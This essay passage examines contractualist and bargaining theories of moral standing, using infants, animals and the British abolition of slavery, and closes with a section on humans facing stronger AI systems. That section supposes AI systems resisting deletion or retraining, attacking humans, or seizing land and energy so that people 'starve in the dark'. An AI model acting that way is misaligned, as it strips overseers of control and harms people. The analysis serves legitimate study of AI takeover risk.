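Brian Barry, a political philosopher who adapted Scanlon's test into a theory of justice, asked about this when discussing Rawls. If the original position can include someone to represent a day-old infant, he wrote in a passage Garner quotes, "why not a monkey or a dog?" Scanlon denies that his own answer is speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Matthew Talbert argued in 2006 that this denial fails, and Elmore agrees. If being born to humans is enough, whatever a being can do or will ever be able to do,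 then inclusion depends on species. This seems right about May. The argument about what infants normally become doesn't apply to her, so Scanlon has to rely on her parents being human.

The choice has large practical effects. Garner worries that under Barry's version of the test, the economic interests of agribusiness would always block measures to improve animal welfare. If pigs had trustees, we would have to weigh a company's lost profits against the pigs' suffering, not just against the feelings of people who care about pigs.

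In his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, Carruthers asks why trees shouldn't have representatives as well. Trees have no desires, but things can be good or bad for them. A defender of trustees can answer that a tree has no point of view to represent, since nothing matters to it. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but drawing it there requires first deciding what matters morally.

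Another objection in the notes is that animals' representatives would have no reason to settle for less than equal rights with humans. This works better against a bargain than against Scanlon's test, which requires a trustee to give way when the other side would bear a heavier burden. But the test would still require far more for animals than common sense does, because hardly anyone's objection to paying more for eggs is as serious as a hen's objection to spending her life in a cramped cage.

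Scanlon partly concedes that his test has moral assumptions built into it. In the 2025 paper, he says the requirement to consider the reasons of all affected individuals, and to treat similar reasons as equally important, can plausibly be called a moral condition. He denies that this makes his theory circular, because he is trying to explain why it is appealing to live with others on terms we can justify to them, not to derive this ideal from something non-moral. That is a fair defence when the question is how Rose should treat Bill. But it doesn't settle who belongs among "all affected individuals", so it leaves open whether the pig should have a trustee.

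Elmore would settle this by looking at relationships. A dog may point its nose towards the leash and look back at its owner, expecting a walk. If the owner kicks it in the teeth, he hurts the dog and betrays a bond he helped create. A trustee could object to the betrayal as well as the pain, which undermines Scanlon's first reason for not giving animals trustees. Elmore also applies a test from Scanlon, who says we can recognize from a particular kind of remorse that we have wronged someone. Elmore reports feeling this remorse after yelling at his dog.

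Elmore extends the argument to animals that could have had such relationships, including pigs. Scanlon describes a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney to save you. Such a friend doesn't respect you as a person and only happens to like you. Elmore thinks people who love dogs and eat pigs treat their dogs much as this friend treats you, though he hopes they would change if they thought about it. The argument is weak because many people feel no remorse about pigs. Elmore attributes this to cultural bias, which may be true, but then we need some other way to tell whose remorse to trust.

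### Whether the trustee's word counts for as much

Even a being with a trustee might have a weaker claim than someone who can object in person. Talbert answers that contractualism already treats everyone as their own trustee. The test is what Bill could reasonably reject if he thought carefully, and his actual opinion doesn't settle that. If contractualists can imagine a more thoughtful Bill, they can do the same for May.

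In practice, May is still at a disadvantage because she can't correct her trustee. The test relies mostly on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which don't depend on a person's particular aims. Almost anyone has a reason to avoid daily sedation, so a trustee would notice that, but she might miss that May would gladly accept an earlier bedtime if she could hear a certain song first. Garner notes that Martha Nussbaum regards trusteeship as a weak form of moral entitlement, but agrees with Cohen's reply that the real problem is sloppy trustees.

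Unlike most people, May needs care but will never have to provide it. When Scanlon argues that morality can't demand too much, he points out that each person might be on either side of a rule about helping. If someone could claim another person's organ whenever it would benefit her more, she could lose it to the next person who needed it more. So people can partly judge such a rule by asking whether they would want it for themselves. Scanlon thinks this check is imperfect even for ordinary adults. May's trustee can't use it at all for a rule about night shifts, because May will never work one, so any concern for the burden on the workers has to come from outside her point of view.

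In *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, Cook (2015) raises a deeper objection to Nicholas Southwood's version of contractualism. Southwood bases it on what people would agree to if they could deliberate perfectly, and he gives trustees to those who can't deliberate. Cook objects that this creates two classes of people. Bill, who can deliberate, has standing because of his own capacities, while May, who can't, has it because others consider her. Cook also objects that this treats May's interests as what matters about her, as a utilitarian would, instead of respecting her as an equal. Southwood regards the direct attention to her interests as an advantage.

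Cynthia Stark has a different proposal, based on Rawls. The people who choose the basic principles of justice would consider only those who can cooperate. At a later stage, they would guarantee everyone else a minimum based on need. Cook objects that this denies May an equal claim and treats her as inferior. Christie Hartley instead counts what disabled people contribute to family life through affection and attachment.

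Cook builds on Hartley's idea by lowering the requirements for taking part in an agreement. An adult and a small child can put away toys together even if the child can't make a contract. They pick up different toys, wait for each other to reach the box, and come to rely on each other. Cook thinks sharing goals in this way can create duties between them, and that anyone who can share goals like this should count as an equal.

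This probably gives May a more respectful place than a trustee would. But it leaves out people in a persistent vegetative state and, as Cook says, many animals. It also seems odd to make May's standing depend on whether she can help tidy a room, when her complaint about the sedatives would be just as serious if she couldn't.

### Rawls's heads of families

Rawls had a related problem with future generations, who can't take part in choosing the principles that will affect them. He suggested thinking of the people behind the veil of ignorance as "heads of families" who want their nearest descendants to do well. Like a trustee, a head of a family looks after someone who is absent, but does so out of personal desire. A trustee's duty to speak for May doesn't depend on anyone loving her.

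In his notes, Carruthers considers using family lines to cover everyone who can't reason, since every human is descended from rational agents. But not everyone has children or cares about their parents, so a person behind the veil might gamble on having no such ties and choose rules that neglect the young and the old. In Scanlon's version, where people know who they are, a childless person might object to the burden of protecting other people's children. An appeal to family feeling wouldn't move someone who has none, but a trustee for the children could answer that they would lose far more without protection than the objector would by helping to provide it.

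In 1971 David Richards used a similar device for animals. He assumed that the people behind the veil know that humans generally sympathize with animals. Garner reports that Barry doubted this would achieve much, because people sympathize mostly with pets and little with animals on farms or in laboratories.

### Would competing agents appoint trustees?

However well May's trustee argues, a bargain still gives May nothing if Rose can already take everything. To help May, Rose would have to accept a trustee and agree to settle the matter by reasons instead of power, and she would give something up by doing either.

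She might accept if she could end up like May. In his notes, Carruthers discusses people who plan for their own senility and then, for consistency, protect others with similar minds. He replies that many people don't want such protection for themselves. Some philosophers also think that advanced dementia turns someone into a different person. If so, planning for that later person wouldn't be self-interested. And an egoist who has secured her own protection can be inconsistent and refuse it to others.

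A better argument appeals to love. Carruthers's point that parents couldn't live with a rule treating their children as property also applies to aged relatives. People might accept compensation for damage to a car, but not for harm to a parent. But some communities have permitted infanticide and the killing of the old without collapsing. Carruthers answers that these communities depended on traditional beliefs that we can no longer adopt, and that they lived so close to the edge of survival that everyone might otherwise have died. His argument is plausible for humans, but it gives no reason to agents who have no infants or aged parents, and it wouldn't help May if she had outlived everyone who loved her.

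People who care about May could also refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't, as Bill could for his dog. That would give even Rose a selfish reason to accept a trustee. But Cook points out that those who refuse must be altruistic enough to give up profitable deals, so May would have a trustee because people already cared about her before any bargaining.

The trustee's answer about the sedatives may still be right, and Scanlon never claimed that an egoist would reach it. He thinks we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account. When Southwood objects that this isn't fundamental enough, Scanlon replies that he doesn't see how to go deeper. He calls claims about reasons the bedrock, or perhaps the "shifting sand", on which we must stand.

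Agents might well learn to justify themselves by competing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even contractarians want to do this, because it helps them get what they want from other people. Rose therefore has a selfish reason to explain herself to Bill whenever she needs his help, but none to explain herself to May, or to a trustee who can only tell her what May would say.

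## The British abolition of slavery as a test of bargaining accounts

Many societies protect people like May, which they would not do if moral standing depended on bargaining power. Governments pay for the care of people who will never repay them, and laws in many countries limit what farmers can do to their own animals. Either these protections benefit the powerful in some way that is hard to see, or people act on motives that bargaining theories leave out.

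### Why moral inclusion is an anomaly

*The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, argues that such protections are an anomaly for the standard evolutionary account of morality. On that account, morality helped small groups of hunter-gatherers work together. About 400,000 years ago, early humans started hunting large, dangerous animals with wooden spears. Nobody could do this alone, and the others would stop helping if the strongest hunter kept all the meat. Groups that shared the catch and punished cheats got more food and won more fights with their neighbours, so their rules spread.

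These rules applied within the group. A group that respected weaker neighbours would have given up land and food it could have taken. One that gave animals moral standing would have gone without meat, skins and beasts of burden. Buchanan and Powell conclude that selection would have favoured people who were considerate to insiders and treated outsiders according to what could be gained from them.

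Much of modern morality doesn't fit this pattern. Many people now think that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, that a person's race or sex shouldn't affect their rights, and that every human being has rights against their own government. They also think it unjust to abandon people with severe disabilities, even if nobody else would suffer for it. Buchanan and Powell deny that these changes are moves from a bad Nash equilibrium to one that everybody prefers, because they leave some people worse off.

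The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers an explanation that a contractarian could use. He argues that excluding people has become imprudent, partly because technology gives the poor and oppressed new ways to retaliate violently. If so, moral inclusion extends the old bargain to more people. Buchanan and Powell answer that animals can't retaliate and that people still profit from exploiting them. They add that the costs of global inequality fall mostly on the world's poorest people, so rich countries have little selfish reason to end it.

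People might also gain from looking generous, as Roberts suggested about competition for partners. Buchanan and Powell consider whether generosity attracts mates, as a peacock's tail does, and find it implausible that this benefit would outweigh the losses. Their reply doesn't rule out gains from attracting allies or voters.

Britain's campaign against slavery is a good test of a bargaining account because we can estimate how much the people who brought about the inclusion of enslaved people gave up, and ask how much power the enslaved people had.

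### What Britain gave up

In 1807 Parliament banned the slave trade in British ships and colonies. In 1833 it passed an act to end slavery itself in most of the empire, with exceptions including India, as Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* notes. The act freed more than 800,000 people. Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves, until Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

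In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate the campaign's yearly economic cost from 1808 to 1867, and also estimate that about 5,000 British people died in it, mainly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

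| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Less business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

They give a total of 1.78%, but the items add up to 1.95%, so "nearly 2%" is the safest figure. For comparison, they put rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions at 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

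Most of the 2% is income that Britain would have had if it had carried on as before, so the figure depends on guesses about how trade would have developed. The lost profits of selling people count as a sacrifice here, odd as that may seem, because the question is whether egoists, who would count those profits, would have given them up.

Reciprocity doesn't explain why Britain continued suppressing the slave trade. Even Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates only with others who do the same, and for decades the other slave-trading powers mostly didn't. Several signed treaties and failed to enforce them, and slavers escaped British patrols by changing flags. Britain responded by roughly tripling its patrol ships off West Africa, and in 1850 it fought a short undeclared war against Brazil. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on parliamentary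 votes about ending the patrols. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade mainly explained support for keeping the patrols.

### Was slavery already failing?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that ending slavery served the interests of British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up something it no longer needed, and abolition is not an anomaly for bargaining accounts.

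Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. The figures Kaufmann and Pape collect support his claim for 1807. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in the five years up to abolition. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The decline Williams described was real by 1833, but abolition had helped cause it. Kaufmann and Pape say historians now regard Williams's thesis as discredited.

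Many people at the time also expected to lose money. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa as a result. Later, when sugar grown by free workers proved more expensive than sugar grown by slaves, import duties kept the cheaper sugar out. This cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Britain eventually acted out of self-interest when Parliament equalized the duties in 1846, and demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba.

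### Why the abolitionists cared

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone did anything about it. This changed mainly because of Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt system that also oppressed them at home, and many believed God would punish Britain for it. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen argued that Britain should look to Africa and the West Indies for the causes of its misfortunes in war.

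Some abolitionists probably acted partly from fear that God would punish Britain for slavery. A contractarian might say that they were simply afraid, since God could threaten Britain with ruin even though the enslaved couldn't. But they expected this punishment because they already thought slavery was a terrible wrong, so their fear depended on a moral belief.

Bargaining does explain how the abolitionists got their way, since committed opponents of the trade held only about thirty seats in the House of Commons before 1807. The ruling Tories wanted to look responsive to the public, and they found it easier to give way on the slave trade than on reforming Parliament. After 1832 Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, and elections were often close enough for their votes to decide who governed. Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance between politicians and moral activists a "saintly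 logroll", after logrolling, the practice of trading votes. The activists wouldn't compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so politicians could win their support only by meeting their demands on slavery.

Abolition resembles the deal in which Bill demands protection for his dog. The enslaved gained because people with votes cared about them, and a bargaining theory can take that concern as given without explaining where it came from.

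### Revolts and compensation

Unlike Bill's dog, enslaved people could also act for themselves. Those in Saint-Domingue, France's richest sugar colony, rose up in 1791 and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804. After that, no slave owner in the Caribbean could reasonably believe that the people he enslaved were powerless, like the creatures Hume described.

Another large revolt broke out in Jamaica in 1831. The next year, the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton told the House of Commons that there would be civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. On a bargaining account, the enslaved had made slavery harder to maintain, and Parliament ended it before it became even harder.

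This is probably partly true of 1833, but threats didn't always help. Fear of revolution after 1793 made British conservatives oppose reform of every kind, and abolition stalled until that fear receded. The Jamaican revolt helped partly because planter-led militias responded by killing hundreds of black people and burning Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted the British public. Kaufmann and Pape concentrate on British politics and mention Haiti only in passing, so they may give the enslaved too little credit.

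Revolts explain the campaign against foreign slavers much less well. A captive on a ship to Brazil might threaten the crew or a future owner, but not Britain. If Britain had cared only about its own position, it could have enforced its ban at home and left its rivals to face the danger of revolt.

The terms of emancipation fit a bargaining account best. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Michael Anson and Michael Bennett, 2022) describes the £20 million that the government paid to slave owners as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. That is about £25 for each person freed. Researchers at UCL have documented awards to 46,000 owners, and Kris Manjapra points out that the people they had enslaved got nothing.

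Most of the freed slaves had to keep working for their former owners without pay, under a system called apprenticeship. As in Gauthier's story of masters and slaves, the arrangement didn't last, because the apprentices were unwilling to work under coercion. After another petition campaign, Parliament ended the system in 1838, two years early.

Parliament paid the owners because they could obstruct the deal, and because its members, who were wealthy men, didn't want to set a precedent against private property. Like the bystander in the laboratory, the enslaved had their share decided by other people. Gauthier's proviso would condemn these terms, since the owners had gained their position by making the enslaved worse off. Most abolitionists opposed compensation on similar grounds, arguing that nobody could legitimately own a person. They accepted a bargain that took slavery as its starting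 point because they couldn't get a better one.

### Votes for people who might revolt

Bargaining explains the extension of the vote more easily than it explains abolition. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why a rich elite would give votes to people who could then tax it. They answered that the elite feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise of future redistribution.

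Suppose a revolution would be worth 30 units to the poor. The elite offers them 10 units a year for five years, or 50 in total, which is better for both sides than fighting. But the poor can organize a revolt only this year, perhaps because a bad harvest has brought them together. Once they have gone home, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The poor can therefore count on only the first 10 units, so they are better off revolting. If they get the vote instead, they can take the other 40 through taxes after the crisis has passed.

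Nobody trusts the elite to keep a promise that will later be against its interests, a problem Hobbes's Foole would recognize. Giving the vote to the people who received the promise solves this by moving power to them.

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 fits a bargaining account well. It followed an economic depression, two poor harvests, riots in the countryside and protests so large that many people feared revolution. It also conceded no more than seemed necessary, leaving only one adult man in seven able to vote. The new voters included many Dissenters, who used their power to demand emancipation. So the threat of revolt in Britain indirectly helped enslaved people in Jamaica, but only because some of the new voters cared about them.

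### A law for cattle

In 1822, eleven years before the act that ended slavery, Parliament made it an offence to cruelly beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. The Irish MP Richard Martin promoted the bill. Two years later, he, Buxton and the abolitionist William Wilberforce helped found the society that became the RSPCA, Britain's main animal charity.

Neither fear of revolt nor hope of reward from the animals can explain this law. But the law is weaker evidence against a bargaining account than the campaign against the slave trade, because it required so little of people. They could still work horses hard and kill sheep for meat, and a carter who stopped beating his horse might get more work out of it. Legislators may also have worried that men who were cruel to animals would be cruel to people, which is the kind of reason Carruthers accepts.

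Later laws protecting animals are harder for bargaining accounts to explain. Buchanan and Powell point to bans on blood sports and on research using great apes, and to the money countries spend to reduce animals' fear and pain at slaughter. These laws passed despite opposition from people who lost by them. Slaughterhouses remain open, however, so animals still bear most of the sacrifice.

### When concern widens and narrows

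Buchanan and Powell explain moral inclusion by comparing people to water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop. Armour takes energy and slows them down, so it benefits them only where there are predators. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders works similarly. People develop it when they see signs of attack, disease or competition for scarce resources, and it weakens when those signs are absent. Hostility has drawbacks too, because a group that fears all strangers misses chances to trade, marry and form alliances.

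On this view, a morality that includes outsiders is a "luxury good", likely to be common and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. These conditions aren't enough on their own, because people also have to reflect on their rules and revise them. Some did so when abolitionists arranged for freed slaves to speak in public and show that they could reason as well as anyone.

Some evidence supports the role of conditions. Ethnocentric attitudes are more common in cultures with more infectious disease. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets made fairer offers to strangers in ultimatum games. But a contractarian could also explain the second result, since markets turn strangers into possible trading partners, so it doesn't show that prosperity makes people care about those who have nothing to sell.

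Britain's history only partly fits the theory. Abolition stalled while the ruling class feared revolution, and it passed in 1807, after the victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer. But Britain was still at war with Napoleon, and emancipation later followed a depression and a political crisis. Kaufmann and Pape draw almost the opposite lesson, that costly moral action may be more likely in a country in upheaval. They also think abolitionists were motivated less by a belief in the equal worth of all people than by a religious and national wish to purify England. The two accounts may be compatible if security makes people more willing to include outsiders, while a crisis gives a committed minority more influence over the government.

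False beliefs alone can also make moral concern narrow again. Buchanan and Powell describe how leaders who benefit from hostility portray outsiders as dangerous or diseased. A manual in Nazi Germany instructed teachers to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". People who wrongly expect an attack often behave in ways that provoke one.

Agents under hard competition would find a sacrifice like Britain's harder to sustain. Suppose two groups reinvest everything they produce and would otherwise grow equally fast, but one gives away 2% of its resources each year to outsiders who can't repay it. After 35 years, it will be about half the size of its rival. Britain could afford to lose nearly 2% of its income because it was rich and had by far the strongest navy. Competitors without those advantages might develop strict norms of honesty towards each other,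 as Millidge expects, while anyone who spent much on the powerless fell behind.

Abundance might not help either if the agents had never evolved anything like the human capacity to widen their concern. Buchanan and Powell think humans probably acquired it because their ancestors sometimes gained by cooperating with strangers. Agents with a different history could become safe and rich and still ignore everyone who was no use to them.

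In *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), the philosopher Hanno Sauer objects that the theory concedes too much to pessimists, because it implies that a wider morality can't take hold in the places with the most poverty and violence, which are the places that most need it. He would rely less on empathy and more on reducing people's disgust at outsiders, and above all on institutions that make people cooperate whatever they feel. Buchanan and Powell agree that institutions can do this, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis.

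In their review of the book, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019) object that it gives too much credit to moral reasoning. They think British abolitionism depended on norms and informal institutions that cultural evolution had built up over thousands of years, even if it may look like a sudden success. They also think the book neglects the value of local ties. The abolitionists are a good example of how such ties can help distant strangers. By 1831 they had 1,300 local societies, and about 95% of Methodists signed a petition against slavery in 1833.

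Buchanan and Powell reply that cultural explanations in general need to show why inclusive norms beat their rivals, not just that these norms spread, and they don't think anyone has done this. But their own appeal to reflection has a similar gap. They admit they don't yet have a good account of when people will use their capacity for reflection effectively, and people can reflect for a long time without giving anything up, as Britons did about slavery.

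Institutions can sustain a moral commitment when fewer people feel strongly about it. The British Foreign Office had a Slave Trade Department from 1821, and by 1850, when some MPs tried to withdraw the African patrols, others could argue that national prestige was at stake. But institutions depend on the support of those with the power to remove them. France abolished slavery in its colonies during the Revolution, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

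## Humans and unproductive minds facing stronger AI systems

Enslaved people, people with severe disabilities and farm animals have all depended on what stronger humans chose to do. If AI systems become much more capable than people, humans will depend in the same way on what those systems choose to do.

### Big and Little

Joe Carlsmith tests Gauthier's theory with two men named Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other. If both choose to give, each gets two happy days instead of one. But Big can get three happy days by burning Little alive, and he does so because he cares only about himself.

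Little was a good partner, since trading with him would have doubled what Big could get alone. He dies because burning him gets Big slightly more than trading would. Gauthier's proviso doesn't protect him, because it restrains only people who mean to cooperate, and Big doesn't.

The less Little can contribute, the less it takes to tempt Big to burn him. If Little can give Big only 1.1 happy days, Big will burn Little for 1.2. If Little can give nothing, Big will burn him for anything better than the one day Big could create alone.

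Little would be safer if the two men expected to keep meeting. Suppose they expect *n* meetings, though neither knows which will be the last. Trading every time gives Big 2*n* happy days. Burning Little at the first meeting gives him 3, plus 1 at each later meeting, for a total of *n* + 2. Trading is better for Big if they expect more than two meetings. If Little could give only 1.1 days each time, they would have to expect more than twenty. If he could give 1 or less, Big would do better by burning him however many meetings they expected.

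Carlsmith uses such cases to warn that people who hope to derive morality from game theory may come to expect any sufficiently clever agent to become a cooperative liberal. He thinks this hope makes it harder to predict what advanced AI systems will do, and that such systems might be to humans what Big is to Little. A system whose only goal was to make paper clips would cooperate with humans for as long as doing so got it more paper clips. Current models often cooperate in experiments, but mostly with partners about as strong as themselves.

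### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to make trading with humans worth more to an AI system than fighting them. They have in mind systems that plan far ahead, want things humans don't want, and might win a conflict with humans but couldn't be sure of it.

Today's law treats AI systems as property. If a company finds that its system is pursuing the wrong goal, it can delete or retrain it, and the state will back the company. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

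| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI system does little good, because it already expects deletion. Promising not to delete it also does little good, because humans would lose by keeping the promise, so the system would expect them to break it. The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty, because the loser of a war would have no court to appeal to.

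But courts can enforce small deals. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the deal, and a court removes the gain from cheating by making the cheater pay compensation, much as the binding contracts did in the experiments with language models. For such deals to work, AI systems would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which corporations already have.

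A successful attack is worth 5,000 and a single trade is worth 3 to each side, but an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side will have earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do better to keep trading.

Their calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. If each trade instead counts *d* times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough, so their claim that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed isn't quite right. With one trade a day, the future can lose no more than about a fifth of its value each year. A system that expected its owner to replace it within months wouldn't meet this condition.

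Trade could also make the AI system strong enough to win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. Once it has property and contracts to lose, fines and bans can deter it. They accept that war remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too. They hope that granting AI systems these rights would show them that humans mean to cooperate.

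Even if this kept the peace, the terms could be very bad for humans. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so they have the other 20% to bargain over. If the AI side would instead win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting and humans about 5%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but humans would get at most about 7%. Rawls did not count this kind of division, based on threat advantage, as justice.

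### Laws the strong need for themselves

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans could live comfortably among vastly more capable AI systems, even if human work were worth nothing, as long as the systems protected human property with the same law they used among themselves. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't have many skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Humans could likewise live on their savings in a very rich world. Hanson thinks sharing law with the AI systems matters more than whether they share human values.

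*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trade is a poor substitute for AI systems that want people to be happy. A person gains a lot from trading with the world economy, but she would gain far more if the whole economy were devoted to making her happy. That is true, but the law would still be useful if nobody managed to build such systems.

Hanson's proposal works only if strong AI systems have a reason to keep respecting the property of people they don't need. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he points out that people today could kill or enslave all the retirees and stop supporting them. They don't, partly because it would be hard to organize, and partly because everyone would then worry about which group might be next.

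Suppose ten equally strong groups of AI systems own 99% of the world's wealth and humans own 1%. If the groups rob the humans and share the proceeds, each group's wealth rises from 9.9% to 10%. If the robbery raises a group's risk of losing everything in a later robbery by more than 1 percentage point, the group does better to leave the humans alone. Humans who owned 20% would be in more danger, because each group could then gain 2% of the world's wealth and would accept an added risk of up to 20 percentage points.

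*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* adds that plotters would find it hard to recruit a majority in secret, since anyone they approached could report them. Neither reason requires AI systems to feel sympathy for humans. But both fail if one system is stronger than all the others combined, because it wouldn't need anyone's help or fear anyone's revenge.

They also fail if there is a clear dividing line. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that the strong could then rob everyone on one side of it without worrying that they would be next. The line between humans and AIs is about as clear as any. Farmers treat pigs as property and still respect each other's property, and for centuries British law treated enslaved people as property while still protecting the property of the powerful.

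Hanson is aware of this danger. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommends making the distinction between humans and AI systems less prominent and using the same institutions for both. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* suggests that a wide range of robots and human–robot hybrids would blur the distinction. This might work for a while, but strong AI systems could restore the distinction whenever it suited them.

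Humans might also become unable to follow the law. Hanson remarks that people don't really like wild animals, which don't keep the law and are hard to form productive relations with. If AI systems made contracts that were too fast and complicated for any human to understand, they might come to see humans much the same way.

### When trade pays and when taking pays more

The hope that human work will keep its value rests on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others are better at it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that half hour.

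They also imagine an AI system that wants only to discover prime numbers. Suppose it has a limited number of computer chips, and each chip can either search for primes or control a robot that repairs servers. Bill can do the same two jobs, but much more slowly.

| | Primes found per hour | Servers repaired per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **One chip** | 100 | 10 |
| **Bill** | 0.1 | 1 |

The chip is a thousand times better than Bill at finding primes and ten times better at repairs. But each repair takes a tenth of an hour of chip time, in which the AI system could find 10 primes. If it can compensate Bill for each repair with something worth less to it than 10 primes, such as a medicine it has already designed, it should hire him. If he works 2,000 hours a year, he frees enough chip time to find 20,000 more primes.

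Bill becomes more useful to the AI system if it gets better at finding primes, which is what it cares about most. If each chip could find 1,000 primes an hour but was no better at repairs, his year's work would be worth 200,000 primes. His pay might not rise, though. If billions of people can do the same job, they may compete until they earn barely more than they could elsewhere.

This reasoning compares hiring Bill with ignoring him, but leaves out the option of taking what he lives on. Suppose the AI system has plenty of chips but not enough energy, and running a chip for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A person who eats 2,000 calories a day takes in about 850 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to run a chip for 850 hours and find 85,000 primes. Even if Bill works for free, the AI system would find 65,000 more primes by taking his energy and repairing the servers itself. The farmland that grows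 his food could also hold solar panels, which capture far more usable energy than crops do.

Salib and Goldstein recognize this problem. They say that a system short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark", while a system short of chips could keep hiring people indefinitely. They add that a powerful AI system might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it could also build more chips, which would need more energy. The shortage would end only if the energy supply kept growing faster than the system's uses for it, and a system that wants to find as many primes as possible can always use more energy.

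Hanson's proposal does better here if the law is enforced. Bill could rent his land to the AI system and live on the income without repairing anything. The better use the AI system could make of the land, the more rent he could charge, but the more reason it would have to steal the land. It would respect his ownership only if it would lose more by robbing him than 65,000 primes plus the rent it would otherwise pay. Other AI systems would have to impose that loss, since Bill can't.

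### Meeting someone stronger

An AI system that had nothing to fear on Earth might still meet something stronger one day. That possibility could give it a selfish reason to spare the weak, hoping that the stronger party would spare it.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that powers far more advanced than humans probably exist. The universe may be large enough to contain many such civilizations, or we may be living in a simulation run by one. He calls these powers the cosmic host and thinks they may have norms of their own. A civilization they can't reach today may come within their reach later, so it has a prudential reason to respect their norms now. Bostrom concludes that humans should build AI systems that respect these norms too.

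In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch imagines civilizations that can't communicate but can reason about what the others would accept. He thinks they would probably agree to respect boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, and to cross them only with consent. This norm would protect Little even if he had nothing to offer, and anyone who might meet someone stronger would have a reason to want it. But Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms.

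Scott Alexander's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* shows how easily such an agreement can fail. He imagines a hundred men, numbered by strength, who meet in random pairs. The stronger man can always oppress the weaker one at no risk to himself, and a god enforces any promise they make. Someone proposes a ban on oppression that hurts the victim a hundred times as much as it helps the oppressor. Mr. 99 would like everyone to accept the ban. Without it, he is the stronger man in about 99 meetings out of 100, so he gains 99 units by oppressing others but loses 100 when he meets Mr. 100.

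But Mr. 100 never loses a fight, so he won't sign. Mr. 99 then has no reason to sign either, since the only man who could oppress him isn't bound. Mr. 98 can work this out and refuses for the same reason, and so on down to Mr. 2. So nobody promises to show mercy, even though everyone except Mr. 100 might hope for it from someone stronger.

Alexander suggests that the agreement might survive if the weak could form coalitions or if fights depended partly on luck. Suppose a man's chance of winning is his number divided by the sum of both fighters' numbers. Mr. 100 would then lose to Mr. 50 a third of the time. If that were typical of his fights, he would accept a ban on any oppression that harmed the victim more than twice as much as it benefited the oppressor. So the argument that anyone might meet someone stronger requires that nobody can be sure of always winning.

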